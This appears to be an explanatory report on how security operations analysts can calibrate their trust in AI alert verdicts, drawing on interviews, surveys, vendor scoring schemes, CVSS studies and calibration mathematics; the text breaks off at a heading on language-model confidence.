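# Trust calibration in AI-driven security decisions: what an analyst needs to verify an AI output

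## Alerts, analysts and what it means to trust an AI verdict

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computers and networks for signs of attack and investigates them. Most of its work starts from alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity matches a rule or looks abnormal. Most alerts concern harmless activity, but analysts still have to check them, and the volume wears them down. Software firms and researchers have therefore built AI systems that score, summarize or investigate alerts before a person looks at them. The analyst then has to decide how much to rely on the AI's output. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how often the system is right in a given kind of case.

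### From detection rule to closed ticket

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on fourteen months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university and includes one of its real alerts, with the identifying details removed. On July 6, 2026, at 14:01 UTC, a sensor recorded a machine inside the university opening an encrypted connection to an outside server. Encryption hides the connection's contents, but the machine sends the destination's name in readable form at the start. The name was four common words joined by hyphens, under a domain that the internet company Cloudflare uses for its tunnel service. A detection rule that looks for this pattern fired. A tunnel makes a machine on a private network reachable from outside. Many people use tunnels for ordinary work, but a hacking group called BlueAlpha also uses them to send commands to computers it controls.

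The ticket goes to a tier-1 analyst. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three tiers: tier 1 makes the first decision on each alert, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for threats. In that first decision, called triage, the analyst either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it for deeper investigation.

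To decide, the analyst has to trace an internet address to a device and its owner. At the university this takes four lookups. Threat-intelligence services, which collect reports about addresses seen in attacks, show whether the outside server has a bad record. The analyst then searches the SIEM (security information and event management system), which holds the organization's logs in one place, to find which internal address was in contact with the server at 14:01. Because the network assigns internal addresses to devices temporarily, the analyst checks the lease records to see which device had that address at the time. A device portal then gives the owner. Each lookup after the SIEM search needs the result of the one before it. Banstola and colleagues, whose fieldworkers took regular shifts as tier-1 analysts, found that much of a shift goes into copying values between browser tabs and waiting.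 The judgment itself takes a small fraction of the time. The analyst then writes a closing report, attaches it to the ticket and is accountable for it.

How soon an analyst can stop investigating depends a good deal on which questions they ask first. *HESP* (2026), a paper on triage agents that run on local language models, gives the example of an alert about a burst of failed logins and errors on a website. The alert looks like an attacker trying stolen passwords, but it could also come from an authorized security scan or an administration page open to the public internet. Looking up the busiest source address may return "malicious", which fits several of these explanations equally well. Reading the page's configuration takes one quick query and conclusively confirms or rules out the last explanation, but only someone who had already thought of that explanation would run it.

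The two possible errors in triage carry different risks. An analyst who escalates harmless activity (a false positive) wastes a colleague's time, but the colleague will probably notice and correct the mistake within hours or days. When an analyst closes an alert about a real attack (a false negative), *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) points out that the alert may receive no further review, so the attack can proceed undetected. The analyst then receives no correction until damage appears. Analysts who close alerts on the basis of an AI verdict therefore get very little evidence of how often those verdicts are wrong, and so of how far to trust them.

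The rarity of real attacks pushes analysts toward closing alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right about 9,999 times in 10,000.

### Severity, confidence and base rate

The tunnel alert is labelled "Warning". This label describes severity, which is how much harm the activity would do if the alert were true. An intruder controlling the machine through the tunnel could do serious harm, but the label doesn't indicate how likely it is that there is an intruder.

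Confidence is the tool's stated likelihood that an alert or verdict is true. The printed alert has no confidence figure, and in the text its authors say only that they could not confirm the cause. A figure of 0.7, for example, would be most useful if it were a calibrated probability, one that matches how often the stated outcome occurs. Seven in ten of all the alerts that the tool scored at 0.7 would then be real attacks.

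The base rate is the share of alerts of a given kind that turn out to be real attacks. For this alert, it matters more than anything on the ticket. Students at the university run their own devices, and it is not unusual for one to set up a tunnel. Banstola and colleagues observe that the analyst knows this, but that none of the tools their AI assistant could query contained it. If the same alert came from a bank's payment servers, the rule and severity label would be the same, but the sensible interpretation would be completely different. Tsegai and colleagues use the term "benign triggers" for alerts where the rule has matched correctly and only local context shows that the activity is legitimate.

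Analysts under pressure do not always distinguish between these quantities. The habits that Ndichu and colleagues list for analysts facing a steady stream of weak alerts include skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the tool's severity score. Both leave gaps that a capable attacker can exploit.

### Scores, summaries and verdicts

AI enters this workflow in at least three forms, and each leaves the analyst with something different to check.

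A classifier is a model trained on past alerts that takes an alert's recorded features and returns a score, or a decision to pass or suppress the alert. It may use a lot of context, but a fixed procedure selects it. Tsegai and colleagues write that such systems do not decide what further information to gather when the evidence runs out. The analyst often sees only the score. With no individual claims to verify, the analyst needs to know how well past scores matched past outcomes.

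Large language models (LLMs), which generate text, can also summarize an alert or an incident, which gives the analyst sentences to compare with the logs. The danger is that a summary may contain errors or, less visibly, leave things out. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Diana Kramer and others, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or introduced inaccuracies.

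An agent goes further and runs its own queries. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a workflow of this type. The software sends the alert text and an overview query to an LLM that acts as an investigator, alternating between querying data sources and reading the results. The system then issues a verdict, which in most SOCs amounts to benign, malicious or uncertain. The university's assistant works similarly and also drafts the closing report. The analyst has to check whether each statement is accurate and whether the agent searched in the right places. In the failed-login example, an agent could report the threat-intelligence result accurately but reach the wrong verdict because it never read the page's configuration.

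Two records can help with that, and they are easy to confuse because an interface may show them side by side. A reasoning chain is the text in which a model sets out the steps to its verdict. For the tunnel alert, the model might write that the domain fits a pattern BlueAlpha has used, no reputation service lists the server, the device belongs to a student, the purpose of the tunnel is unknown, and the verdict is uncertain. An investigation trace is a record of each query and its result, kept by software rather than written by the model. It would contain the lease lookup, with the time, the address and the raw response. A model can write that a reputation check came back clean when no check took place, but the trace would then have no entry for it.

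The university's assistant keeps both, and its interface lets an analyst see which query produced a given claim. Even a complete trace only lists the searches the agent ran, so someone still has to judge whether those were enough. One tool's trace also doesn't settle disagreements between tools. A SOC would need a single source of truth for that, one agreed record from which every tool and analyst takes the facts about an alert.

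### Calibrated trust

The vocabulary of calibrated trust comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior that may follow. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. People misuse automation when their trust exceeds its capability. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People with too little trust stop using automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

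Lee and See add two properties that matter in a SOC. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely it attaches to a particular function or moment. If an AI is right on 98% of phishing alerts and 60% of tunnel alerts, an analyst who trusts it "about 80%" on both will trust it too little on phishing and too much on tunnels, even though 80% is roughly its average accuracy when the two kinds are equally common. Such unevenness is to be expected. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged", strong on some difficult tasks and poor on some simpler ones.

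Asking analysts how much they trust a tool will not show whether they rely on it well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues for measuring what people do with each piece of advice, given whether that advice was correct. For a triage verdict there are four possibilities, since the analyst can accept or reject it and the verdict can be right or wrong.

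| | Analyst follows the verdict | Analyst rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance: the alert gets the right outcome | Under-reliance: the analyst escalates harmless activity, or closes an attack that the AI had caught |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: the analyst closes a real attack, or escalates harmless activity | Appropriate rejection: the analyst's own work can correct the error |

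When analysts trust an AI more, they accept more of its verdicts, both correct and incorrect. Suppose an AI delivers 100 verdicts and 90 are correct. An analyst who follows all of them has no under-reliance but passes on ten errors, and more confidence in the tool would not remove any of them. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

Trusting an AI too little can also cause harm. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis and loses a patient who could have lived. A SOC analyst makes the same mistake by dismissing a correct "malicious" verdict because the last five were wrong.

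The table omits what the analyst would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer and abandons it for wrong advice. Researchers can measure that in an experiment by collecting a first answer before they show the advice, but a working SOC usually cannot, because the AI's verdict is already on the screen when the analyst opens the ticket.

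### What a check may cost

An analyst could avoid over-reliance by repeating every investigation, but then the AI would save no work. Banstola and colleagues state that automation defeats its purpose if verifying the output takes more effort than working the ticket by hand. They define verifiability as an analyst's ability to confirm the information without redoing the work.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put the trade-off into a formal model. Let M be the cost of doing a task by hand, V the cost of checking the AI's output, p the probability that the AI is right, and d the share of its errors that the check catches. Whenever the check catches an error, the worker redoes the task at cost M. If running the AI costs next to nothing, delegating with a check is cheaper than manual work when

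V + (1 − p) × d × M < M.

One analyst at the university estimated that a usual ticket takes about 15 minutes by hand. If, for illustration, the AI is right 90% of the time and the check catches 80% of its errors, analysts redo 8% of tickets, which adds an average of 1.2 minutes per ticket. The check therefore saves time as long as it takes less than 13.8 minutes.

That sounds generous, but the AI route should also be at least as accurate as the analyst working alone. In the model its success rate is p + (1 − p) × d × w, where w is the analyst's own success rate. If w is 95%, the check has to catch about 53% of the AI's errors for the AI route to match the analyst. A ten-second glance easily meets the time condition but may not catch that many. Huang and colleagues assume that deeper checking takes more effort, because obvious errors surface first and later ones require recomputation or an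 expert's opinion. They also show that a worker who is poor at spotting errors can rationally skip the check, without any psychological bias, because the effort achieves so little.

The model is theoretical, and some of its simplifications matter here. It counts every correct AI answer as a success, so it leaves out analysts who reject correct verdicts. It also assigns the same loss to every failure, whereas in triage a missed attack usually does far more harm than a needless escalation. Some verdicts probably also take more work to check than others. A single log entry may be enough to confirm a "malicious" verdict, but confirming "benign" means establishing that nothing important is missing, which can take almost as much work as repeating the investigation. Benign verdicts most need checking, because a wrong one means a missed attack, but they may also be the hardest to check.

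Better presentation can reduce the effort of verification. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers more efficiently, and no less accurately, when they saw either retrieved source passages or an LLM's explanation. The explanations also increased reliance on answers that the AI had synthesized. This calls for caution because *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often whether or not it was right. In the terms of our model, a persuasive paragraph can reduce V while leaving d unchanged or lowering it. For the tunnel alert, an analyst can quickly read an explanation that the device belongs to a student, but still needs the lease record and the portal entry to verify it.

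## What analysts say about AI alerts in interviews and surveys

The idea that analysts lack a common baseline for trusting AI alerts combines two claims: that individual analysts are unsure how far to rely on a verdict, and that two analysts would treat the same verdict on the same alert differently. Interviews, forum posts and surveys contain plenty of evidence that analysts are unsure, but very little on whether they disagree. Analysts can report their own uncertainty, but they can hardly know whether others would treat an alert differently, because they mostly see only their own tickets.

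### Complaints before language models

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 people who worked in SOCs about false alarms. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, asked 18 practitioners what they thought of machine-learning detection tools and their explanations, and where the tools fell short of older, rule-based ones. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, write that SOCs made little use of AI in this period because its alarms were unreliable and nobody could test the models well enough for high-security environments.

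Analysts can report reliably on false alarms because each one takes up their time, and they usually find out that it was harmless. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts in the 2022 interviews also felt that their decisions got worse under a steady stream of false alarms. This is weaker evidence, because analysts get so little feedback on the attacks they miss.

### What 25 practitioners feared and asked for

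Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026, all of whom had used LLMs. Only seven were SOC analysts. The others were nine security engineers, six managers or chief information security officers, and three red teamers, who attack an organization's systems to find its weak points. In *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues reported earlier interviews with 27 experts, most of them in high-level managerial roles. The mix of roles matters because managers in Thurner and colleagues' interviews emphasized the value of automation, while analysts stressed the need to verify by hand.

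Each participant placed possible uses of LLMs on a grid of impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it. Most liked LLMs for writing reports and summarizing threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis.

The interviewers then presented five risks: hallucination (invented or inaccurate output), bias, model drift, data leakage and over-reliance. In almost every interview, participants gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, mainly because they expected it to lead to missed attacks. The ranking calls for some caution because the researchers chose the five risks and described over-reliance to participants as excessive dependence that may reduce "necessary human oversight", which already implies harm.

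Participants described how over-reliance develops. One SOC manager said it happens gradually, as people find that the LLM works in everyday life and then at work, skip a review because it is easier, and keep skipping reviews until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. Others blamed time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and well-argued wrong answers. A few admitted that they did not always verify LLM output themselves.

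Many participants wanted to see an AI's reasoning and sources so they could check its assessment. Others doubted that this would help. One analyst warned that citations are not always reliable, and an engineer said that LLMs can produce sound arguments for a wrong conclusion. The practitioners interviewed therefore described written reasoning as both a safeguard against over-reliance and a possible cause of it.

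A model's reasoning also can't supply facts that the model never had. About half of the participants attributed unreliable output to missing context. One manager's LLM kept flagging the nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft and the model did not have the backup schedule. An analyst who didn't know when the backups ran could have read the model's reasoning and found nothing wrong with it.

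A majority argued that LLMs should lean toward false positives and leave the final check to people. That should reduce missed attacks, but it would bring back the false alarms that analysts complained about in 2022. Because real attacks are rare, even a slight increase in the false positive rate could add a lot of work.

Some participants said that only experts can reliably spot errors in LLM output, while others thought LLMs were most useful to junior staff. If both are right, the people who gain most from LLM output are the least able to tell when it is wrong. In a survey by ISC2 (2026), which certifies security professionals, 56% of participants thought AI had reduced the need for entry-level positions over the past year. People learn to investigate by hand in those positions, so the supply of experts may shrink too.

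### Forum posts and chat logs

Forum users choose their own topics, so their posts offer a check on interviews in which researchers supply the list of risks. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 892 posts about LLM tools from three Reddit security forums between December 2022 and September 2025. They recorded which aspects of the tools people discussed and whether their opinions were positive or negative.

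Posts were mostly positive about efficiency (54 positive, 10 negative) and mostly negative about reliability (3 positive, 55 negative). Some people who found the tools fast still distrusted the results, sometimes in the same post. One senior analyst wrote that an LLM had cut the average time to triage an alert from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, but that his team did not let it take any action. In the ten negative posts on efficiency, people wrote that analysts lose some of the time they save to verifying the output.

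People most often mentioned using AI for triage and incident response. Among the tools people said they were actively using, Nath and colleagues found a shift toward lower-risk tasks that give the analyst more control and are easier to verify. Only five posts described handing whole classes of routine work to a fully autonomous system. Practitioners seem to delegate according to how easily they can check the result, which is sensible when they don't know the error rate.

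The forum evidence also has weaknesses. Nath and colleagues could not verify anyone's job, and Reddit users tend to be keener on new technology than other practitioners. People may also be more likely to post about a tool that has disappointed them. The 55 negative posts show that complaints about reliability are common in these discussions, but they cannot be used to estimate the share of analysts who would agree.

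Wong, Luo and colleagues (2026) had similar findings when they interviewed 28 cybersecurity professionals in 26 organizations for *The Impact of Emerging AI Practices on the Cybersecurity Workforce*. Banstola and colleagues summarize the result as substantial use of LLMs alongside concerns about reliability, verification, data leakage and a lack of organizational guidance.

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2026) examined logs of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one SOC sent to an LLM over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help making sense of technical data and wording their reports, and made the decisions themselves. At least in that SOC, the logs support what practitioners say about keeping control. Thurner and colleagues report that 31% of the queries were about understanding commands. An analyst can often test the answer to such a query against the documentation or the log, which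 is much harder to do with a verdict on a whole alert.

### What the survey percentages count

Surveys reach more people than interviews, but their results depend heavily on the question, as figures for AI adoption show. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that active use of AI in cybersecurity strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, based on a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company. Tarre (2026), in *AI adoption rises as cybersecurity staff feel squeezed*, gives 83% from a study by the professional association ISSA and the research firm Omdia, but that figure includes organizations that only plan to use AI. Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents that investigate alerts, found that 39% of its respondents used AI in full production. An analyst who pastes a log line into a chatbot could count toward the 78% but not the 39%.

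The figures on trust vary even more:

- SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* reports from an ISC2 survey that 89% of respondents had experienced AI recommendations that led to incorrect outcomes at their organizations.
- Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports from the SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals that 63% saw significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats.
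- ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports from the Dropzone AI survey that 25% worried about incorrect AI investigations or actions affecting security.

These results are compatible because each survey counted something different. ISC2 counted people who had seen at least one bad outcome, SANS counted those who considered the problems significant, and Dropzone AI counted those who named a particular worry. None of these counts measures how often the tools are wrong. A respondent who has seen ten mistakes in 10,000 verdicts and one who has seen ten in 20 can both report that AI has led to incorrect outcomes, but the first should rely on their tool much more than the second.

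In the same ISC2 survey, 65% said they spent more time deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations, and 63% said they spent more time reviewing and validating AI output. Some of that increase is unavoidable, since a team that had no AI recommendations before spent no time reviewing them. SecureWorld concludes that the time automated triage saves is often lost to checking, but these percentages show how many people reported an increase, not how many hours it took, so they can't establish whether a team gains or loses time overall.

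ITPro's *Cyber professionals are flocking to AI tools* reports that 32% of ISC2's respondents said AI had made workplace stress worse, although nearly half said it had reduced it. Those under higher stress were significantly more likely to spend longer deciding when to trust AI output. Stress could cause the hesitation, hesitation could cause the stress, or a poor tool could cause both. Half of the participants said their organization holds human decision-makers accountable when an AI recommendation goes wrong, which gives analysts a good reason to hesitate.

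Answers also vary by role. When SANS surveyed leaders separately, their top concerns were whether vendors' products work and whether vendors handle data responsibly, each named by 42%. SANS observes that leaders focus more on vendors than on the tools' day-to-day reliability, where practitioners report problems.

The sponsor's interest matters most in the Dropzone AI survey. ITPro's article on the survey gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the questions. According to the article, UK firms reported the highest use of AI in SOCs and investigated the smallest share of their alerts. A Dropzone AI vice-president attributes this to chatbots that work only when a person operates them, and recommends autonomous agents, which his company sells. SOCs with the largest backlogs may also have turned to AI first, which would explain the same result.

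### What people say and what they do

Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they validate LLM output, and their interviews give reason for concern. Almost all participants said that running LLMs on an organization's own machines easily reduces the risk of data leakage, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services in their SOC. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and passes them to the model, came up in nearly every interview as a remedy for hallucination, but only one participant mentioned using it in practice. Participants' statements that a human always reviews the output are therefore much stronger evidence that they believe in this rule than that they follow it at the end of a long shift.

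Even analysts who answer honestly can report only the errors they have noticed. According to Help Net Security, the failures reported in the SANS survey were mainly false positives, trouble spotting new threats and confident output that turned out to be wrong. False positives may be the most common failure, but they are also the easiest to see, whereas an analyst may never notice that an alert was wrongly closed. A SOC could therefore have a serious over-reliance problem even if its analysts are satisfied and rarely complain.

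For the AI's verdicts and analysts' own decisions, interviews and questionnaires provide only analysts' recollections, averaged over months, and they don't establish which were correct. Analysts also say what troubles them and what they need, above all sources they can check and knowledge of local systems. Experiments are needed to test whether these would improve their decisions.

### Do analysts share a baseline?

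The evidence that organizations lack common rules is reasonably consistent. Wong's interviewees raised the lack of guidance. HostingAdvice's *Cyware Survey* reports that 77% of more than 100 security professionals polled at the RSAC 2026 conference wanted AI tools with human oversight, but only 32% had clear rules for using them. The exact figures deserve little weight because the security firm Cyware ran the poll and people at a trade conference are not a random sample.

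Thurner's participants also disagreed about how harmful an error would be. One analyst was willing to let an LLM lock accounts automatically, because an administrator can undo a mistaken lock the next day and a delayed response could be worse. Another considered automated actions too risky. These two analysts could agree on how likely a verdict is to be right and still act on it differently.

Banstola and colleagues, however, write that analysts at the university who closed the same type of alert reached the same conclusion by different routes. Some looked up every outside address before opening the internal logs. Others identified the device first and dropped the outside lookups once they had an innocent explanation for the traffic. This suggests that colleagues who know the same network can apply the same standard for a verdict while following different procedures. The observation is about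 types of alert, though, and is not a count of matching decisions.

Such a count would require several analysts to judge the same alerts independently. Neither Thurner and colleagues nor Nath and colleagues did this, and a questionnaire about AI in general is no substitute. Because nearly all alerts are harmless, a high overall agreement rate would not show that analysts agree on which alerts to escalate. If two analysts each escalate 100 of 10,000 alerts and only 25 are the same, they agree on 98.5% of all alerts but disagree on 150 of the 175 that at least one of them escalated.

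Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two analysts who each escalated 1% of alerts at random would agree on 98.02% of them. The pair in the example therefore scores (0.985 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.24, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

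Nath and colleagues used a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, to check whether their own labels agreed. Two researchers independently labelled the same forum posts using shared written definitions, compared the results and revised the definitions. They needed eight rounds before every label reached their threshold of 0.8. A SOC that wants its analysts to interpret AI verdicts consistently may need comparable effort.

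Analysts in such a test would also need the same local facts, because a university analyst and a bank analyst could treat the tunnel alert differently and both be right.

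## What a severity or confidence score can tell an analyst

Two analysts who know the same local facts can treat an alert differently if they interpret its score differently. Vendors use "high", "severity" and "confidence" for different quantities, and they rarely show how often past alerts with the same score turned out to be attacks.

### What "high" means in different tools

Microsoft alone uses "severity" in three ways. In Sentinel, its SIEM, severity means the potential negative impact of an activity. Microsoft's *Create a custom analytics rule from scratch* says to match it to the impact "should the rule be a true positive", so a high-severity alert can still be very unlikely to be true. In Defender for Cloud, severity reflects likelihood. According to *Understand security alerts*, it depends on the product's confidence in its finding and in the malicious intent behind the activity,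 and "high" means that an attacker has probably compromised the resource. Defender for Identity, which monitors user accounts, combines impact and likelihood. *View and Manage security alerts* lists the access an attacker might have, the potential impact and the likelihood of a true positive, but doesn't give their weights.

Microsoft shows alerts from all three products in one queue. When Sentinel takes in an alert from another service, the source service defines the severity. An analyst who sorts the queue by severity therefore compares estimates of harm with estimates of probability. A separate confidence figure would help, but Microsoft makes both confidence fields optional in the format that carries Defender for Cloud alerts to Sentinel.

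Splunk, another SIEM vendor, publishes its formula in *How are risk score calculated for RBA*. The risk score is impact times confidence divided by 100, and whoever writes a detection sets both numbers by judgment. In Splunk's example, an impact of 80 and a confidence of 70 give a score of 56. An impact of 100 with a confidence of 56 gives the same score, as does an impact of 56 with a confidence of 100. A score of 56 could therefore mean a disaster that is only slightly more likely than not, or a moderate problem that is certain. Splunk also adds up scores for each device with no upper limit, and states that its range is not an industry standard. Sublime Security's *Rule Severity* also combines impact and confidence for email alerts, as "confidence-weighted impact", but gives no formula.

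Separate severity and confidence scores may not separate harm from likelihood. In OPSWAT's *Severity and Confidence*, which documents a network monitoring product, severity depends on the strength of the evidence. For example, if a machine connects to the same outside server 15 times in four hours, the alert is low, and at 50 connections it is critical. The confidence score, from 0.40 to 0.99, expresses how likely the alert is to be real. Both numbers therefore measure evidence rather than harm. OPSWAT nevertheless instructs analysts to treat a high alert at 0.40 as more urgent than a medium alert at 0.94. That order would make sense if high alerts threatened more than twice the harm, which the labels do not measure. A match with OPSWAT's lists of known-bad addresses automatically sets the alert to critical and 0.99, so an outdated entry would also produce 0.99.

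Mandiant's *Alert Scoring at Machine Scale with a Human Touch* (2023) describes a cleaner separation of confidence from severity, in a service that searches social media and criminal forums for threats to its customers. Analysts write many small tests, each of which votes malicious or benign. A model weights the votes by how often the tests return each result and how often they agree with one another, then produces a confidence score from 0 to 100. Scores below 40 mean benign, 40 to 60 indeterminate, 60 to 80 suspicious and above 80 malicious. A decision tree then sorts the alerts that pass this stage by potential harm.

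Mandiant reports that 35.4% of alerts had low confidence. Of the rest, 62.3% were low severity, 32.8% medium and 4.9% high, so about 3% of all alerts were rated high severity. In this system, a "high" rating tells an analyst that the alert passed a likelihood check before its potential harm was assessed. These percentages describe workload and do not show how many alerts were real threats. The model learns from agreement among its tests, so a confidence of 80 is a weighted vote and does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the threat is real.

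### Inconsistent ratings of vulnerabilities

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Raters choose values for eight metrics, such as whether an attack needs a user to do something, and a formula turns these into a score from 0 to 10. CVSS doesn't rate alerts, so a score of 9.8 is no evidence that anyone is attacking. Research on CVSS is useful here because it tests whether people who share a detailed written standard give the same ratings.

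*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate common vulnerabilities. One was stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page and the code runs for every visitor. The official examples count visiting the page as user interaction, but only 58% of raters did. The agreement coefficient was 0.02, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is full agreement. Nine months later, 59 participants re-rated two of their earlier cases, and 68% of them changed a severity rating. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference. People who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30% had never read it. The study used metrics and vulnerabilities chosen because experts found them contentious, so disagreement across all vulnerabilities is probably lower.

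Organizations also rate the same vulnerability differently. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares ratings from the US National Vulnerability Database with those from software makers and other bodies that register vulnerabilities. About 61% of the entries in the paper's regression data conflicted (26,931 of 43,997). Some of these conflicts are legitimate, because a flaw can be harder to exploit in a version of the software with extra protection on by default.

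Such differences in setup can't easily explain every conflict, however. When Zhang and colleagues grouped Microsoft's entries that had the same description, type of weakness and product, Microsoft's own ratings differed within 75 of the 159 groups. An AI model trained on one organization's scores could lose up to 40% of its accuracy on another's, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may be learning the first organization's appetite for risk.

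Different scoring systems agree even less. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied four systems to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found very low agreement. CVSS measures severity, whereas the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) reasonably argues that two such scores can differ without either being wrong, because they measure different dimensions of risk.

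Koscinski and colleagues also criticize EPSS because fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities that the US government listed as exploited had ever scored above 50% before they were listed. This shows that EPSS rarely gave a strong warning, but it doesn't show that its probabilities were wrong. Suppose EPSS gave 1,000 vulnerabilities a 10% chance of being exploited, and attackers exploited 100 of them. The forecast would be exactly right, even though none of the 100 had scored above 50%.

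### From detection rate to probability

A detector's error rates don't directly answer the analyst's question, which is how likely a flagged event is to be an attack. The answer also depends on how common attacks are. Let b be the share of attacks among the events a detector screens, s the share of attacks it flags and f the share of benign events it wrongly flags. Bayes' rule gives

P(attack | flag) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

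The numerator counts the flagged attacks, and the denominator counts everything flagged. For a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of benign events, 100,000 events produce the following results:

| Share of attacks among events | Attacks flagged | Benign events flagged | Chance that a flagged event is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 90,000 | 68% |
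| 1% | 950 of 1,000 | 4,950 of 99,000 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 of 100 | 4,995 of 99,900 | 2% |

The last column is the base rate of the alerts that reach the analyst. The detector has the same error rates in all three rows, so a vendor could truthfully advertise "95% detection" to all three customers. The effect is even stronger at the large SOC where only 0.01% of alerts were linked to a true attack. If an AI system reviewed those alerts with the same error rates, only about one in 530 of its "malicious" verdicts would be correct.

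The calculation is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by s/f, here 19, so odds of 1 to 999 become 19 to 999, a probability of about 2%. A flag from a second detector with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 19 again and raise the probability to 27%, if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If both detectors use the same list of suspicious addresses, the second flag may barely change the odds.

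### Calibration

In symbols, a score is calibrated if, for every value p,

P(attack | score = p) = p.

A reliability diagram compares a tool's scores with the outcomes of past alerts. The SOC sorts the alerts into bands by score and plots each band's average score on the horizontal axis against its share of real attacks on the vertical axis. A calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the tool overstates the chance of an attack. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the points' average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of alerts in each band. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² across all alerts, where p is the alert's score as a probability and y is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. Zero is the best value for both measures.

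A low expected calibration error (ECE) can still mislead when attacks are rare. If 0.1% of alerts are attacks, a tool that gives every alert a score of zero has an ECE of 0.001, even though it never identifies an attack. An analyst also needs the tool to rank attacks above harmless activity. A score can be calibrated on average but too high for one kind of alert and too low for another.

Two standard methods turn raw scores into better probabilities. Both need past alerts that have known outcomes and were not in the detector's training data, because a model's scores usually look better on that data.

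Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. For a raw score x, the corrected probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(Ax + B)).

The software collects the raw score and outcome of each past alert, finds the values of A and B that make those outcomes most probable, and then uses the formula to convert each new score into a probability. If A is 6 and B is −6.5, for example, a raw score of 0.7 becomes a probability of 9%, and 0.9 becomes 25%.

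Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of an attack. The software sorts past alerts by raw score and compares neighboring groups. Whenever a group has a larger share of attacks than the next group up, the software merges the two and gives both the average share. It repeats this until the shares never fall as the score rises. Suppose four groups of 100 alerts each, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, contained 1, 6, 4 and 20 attacks. The 0.4 group has a larger share of attacks than the 0.6 group, so the software merges them into one group with 10 attacks among 200 alerts. The corrected probabilities are 1%, 5%, 5% and 20%.

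Platt scaling estimates only two values, so it can work with fewer known attacks, but it fits poorly if the true relationship between the score and the probability of an attack isn't S-shaped. Isotonic regression can follow any rising pattern, including accidental ones in a small sample. Neither method can fix a detector that ranks attacks below harmless events, because both normally keep the order of the scores.

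Both methods also build in the base rate of attacks among the alerts they learned from. In the example above, a detector calibrated where 10% of events are attacks would correctly show 68% on a flagged event. If it were moved unchanged to a network where 0.1% of events are attacks, it would still show 68%, but only 2% of its flags would be real attacks. A vendor's calibration on its own data may therefore not hold on a customer's network.

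### Confidence figures from language models

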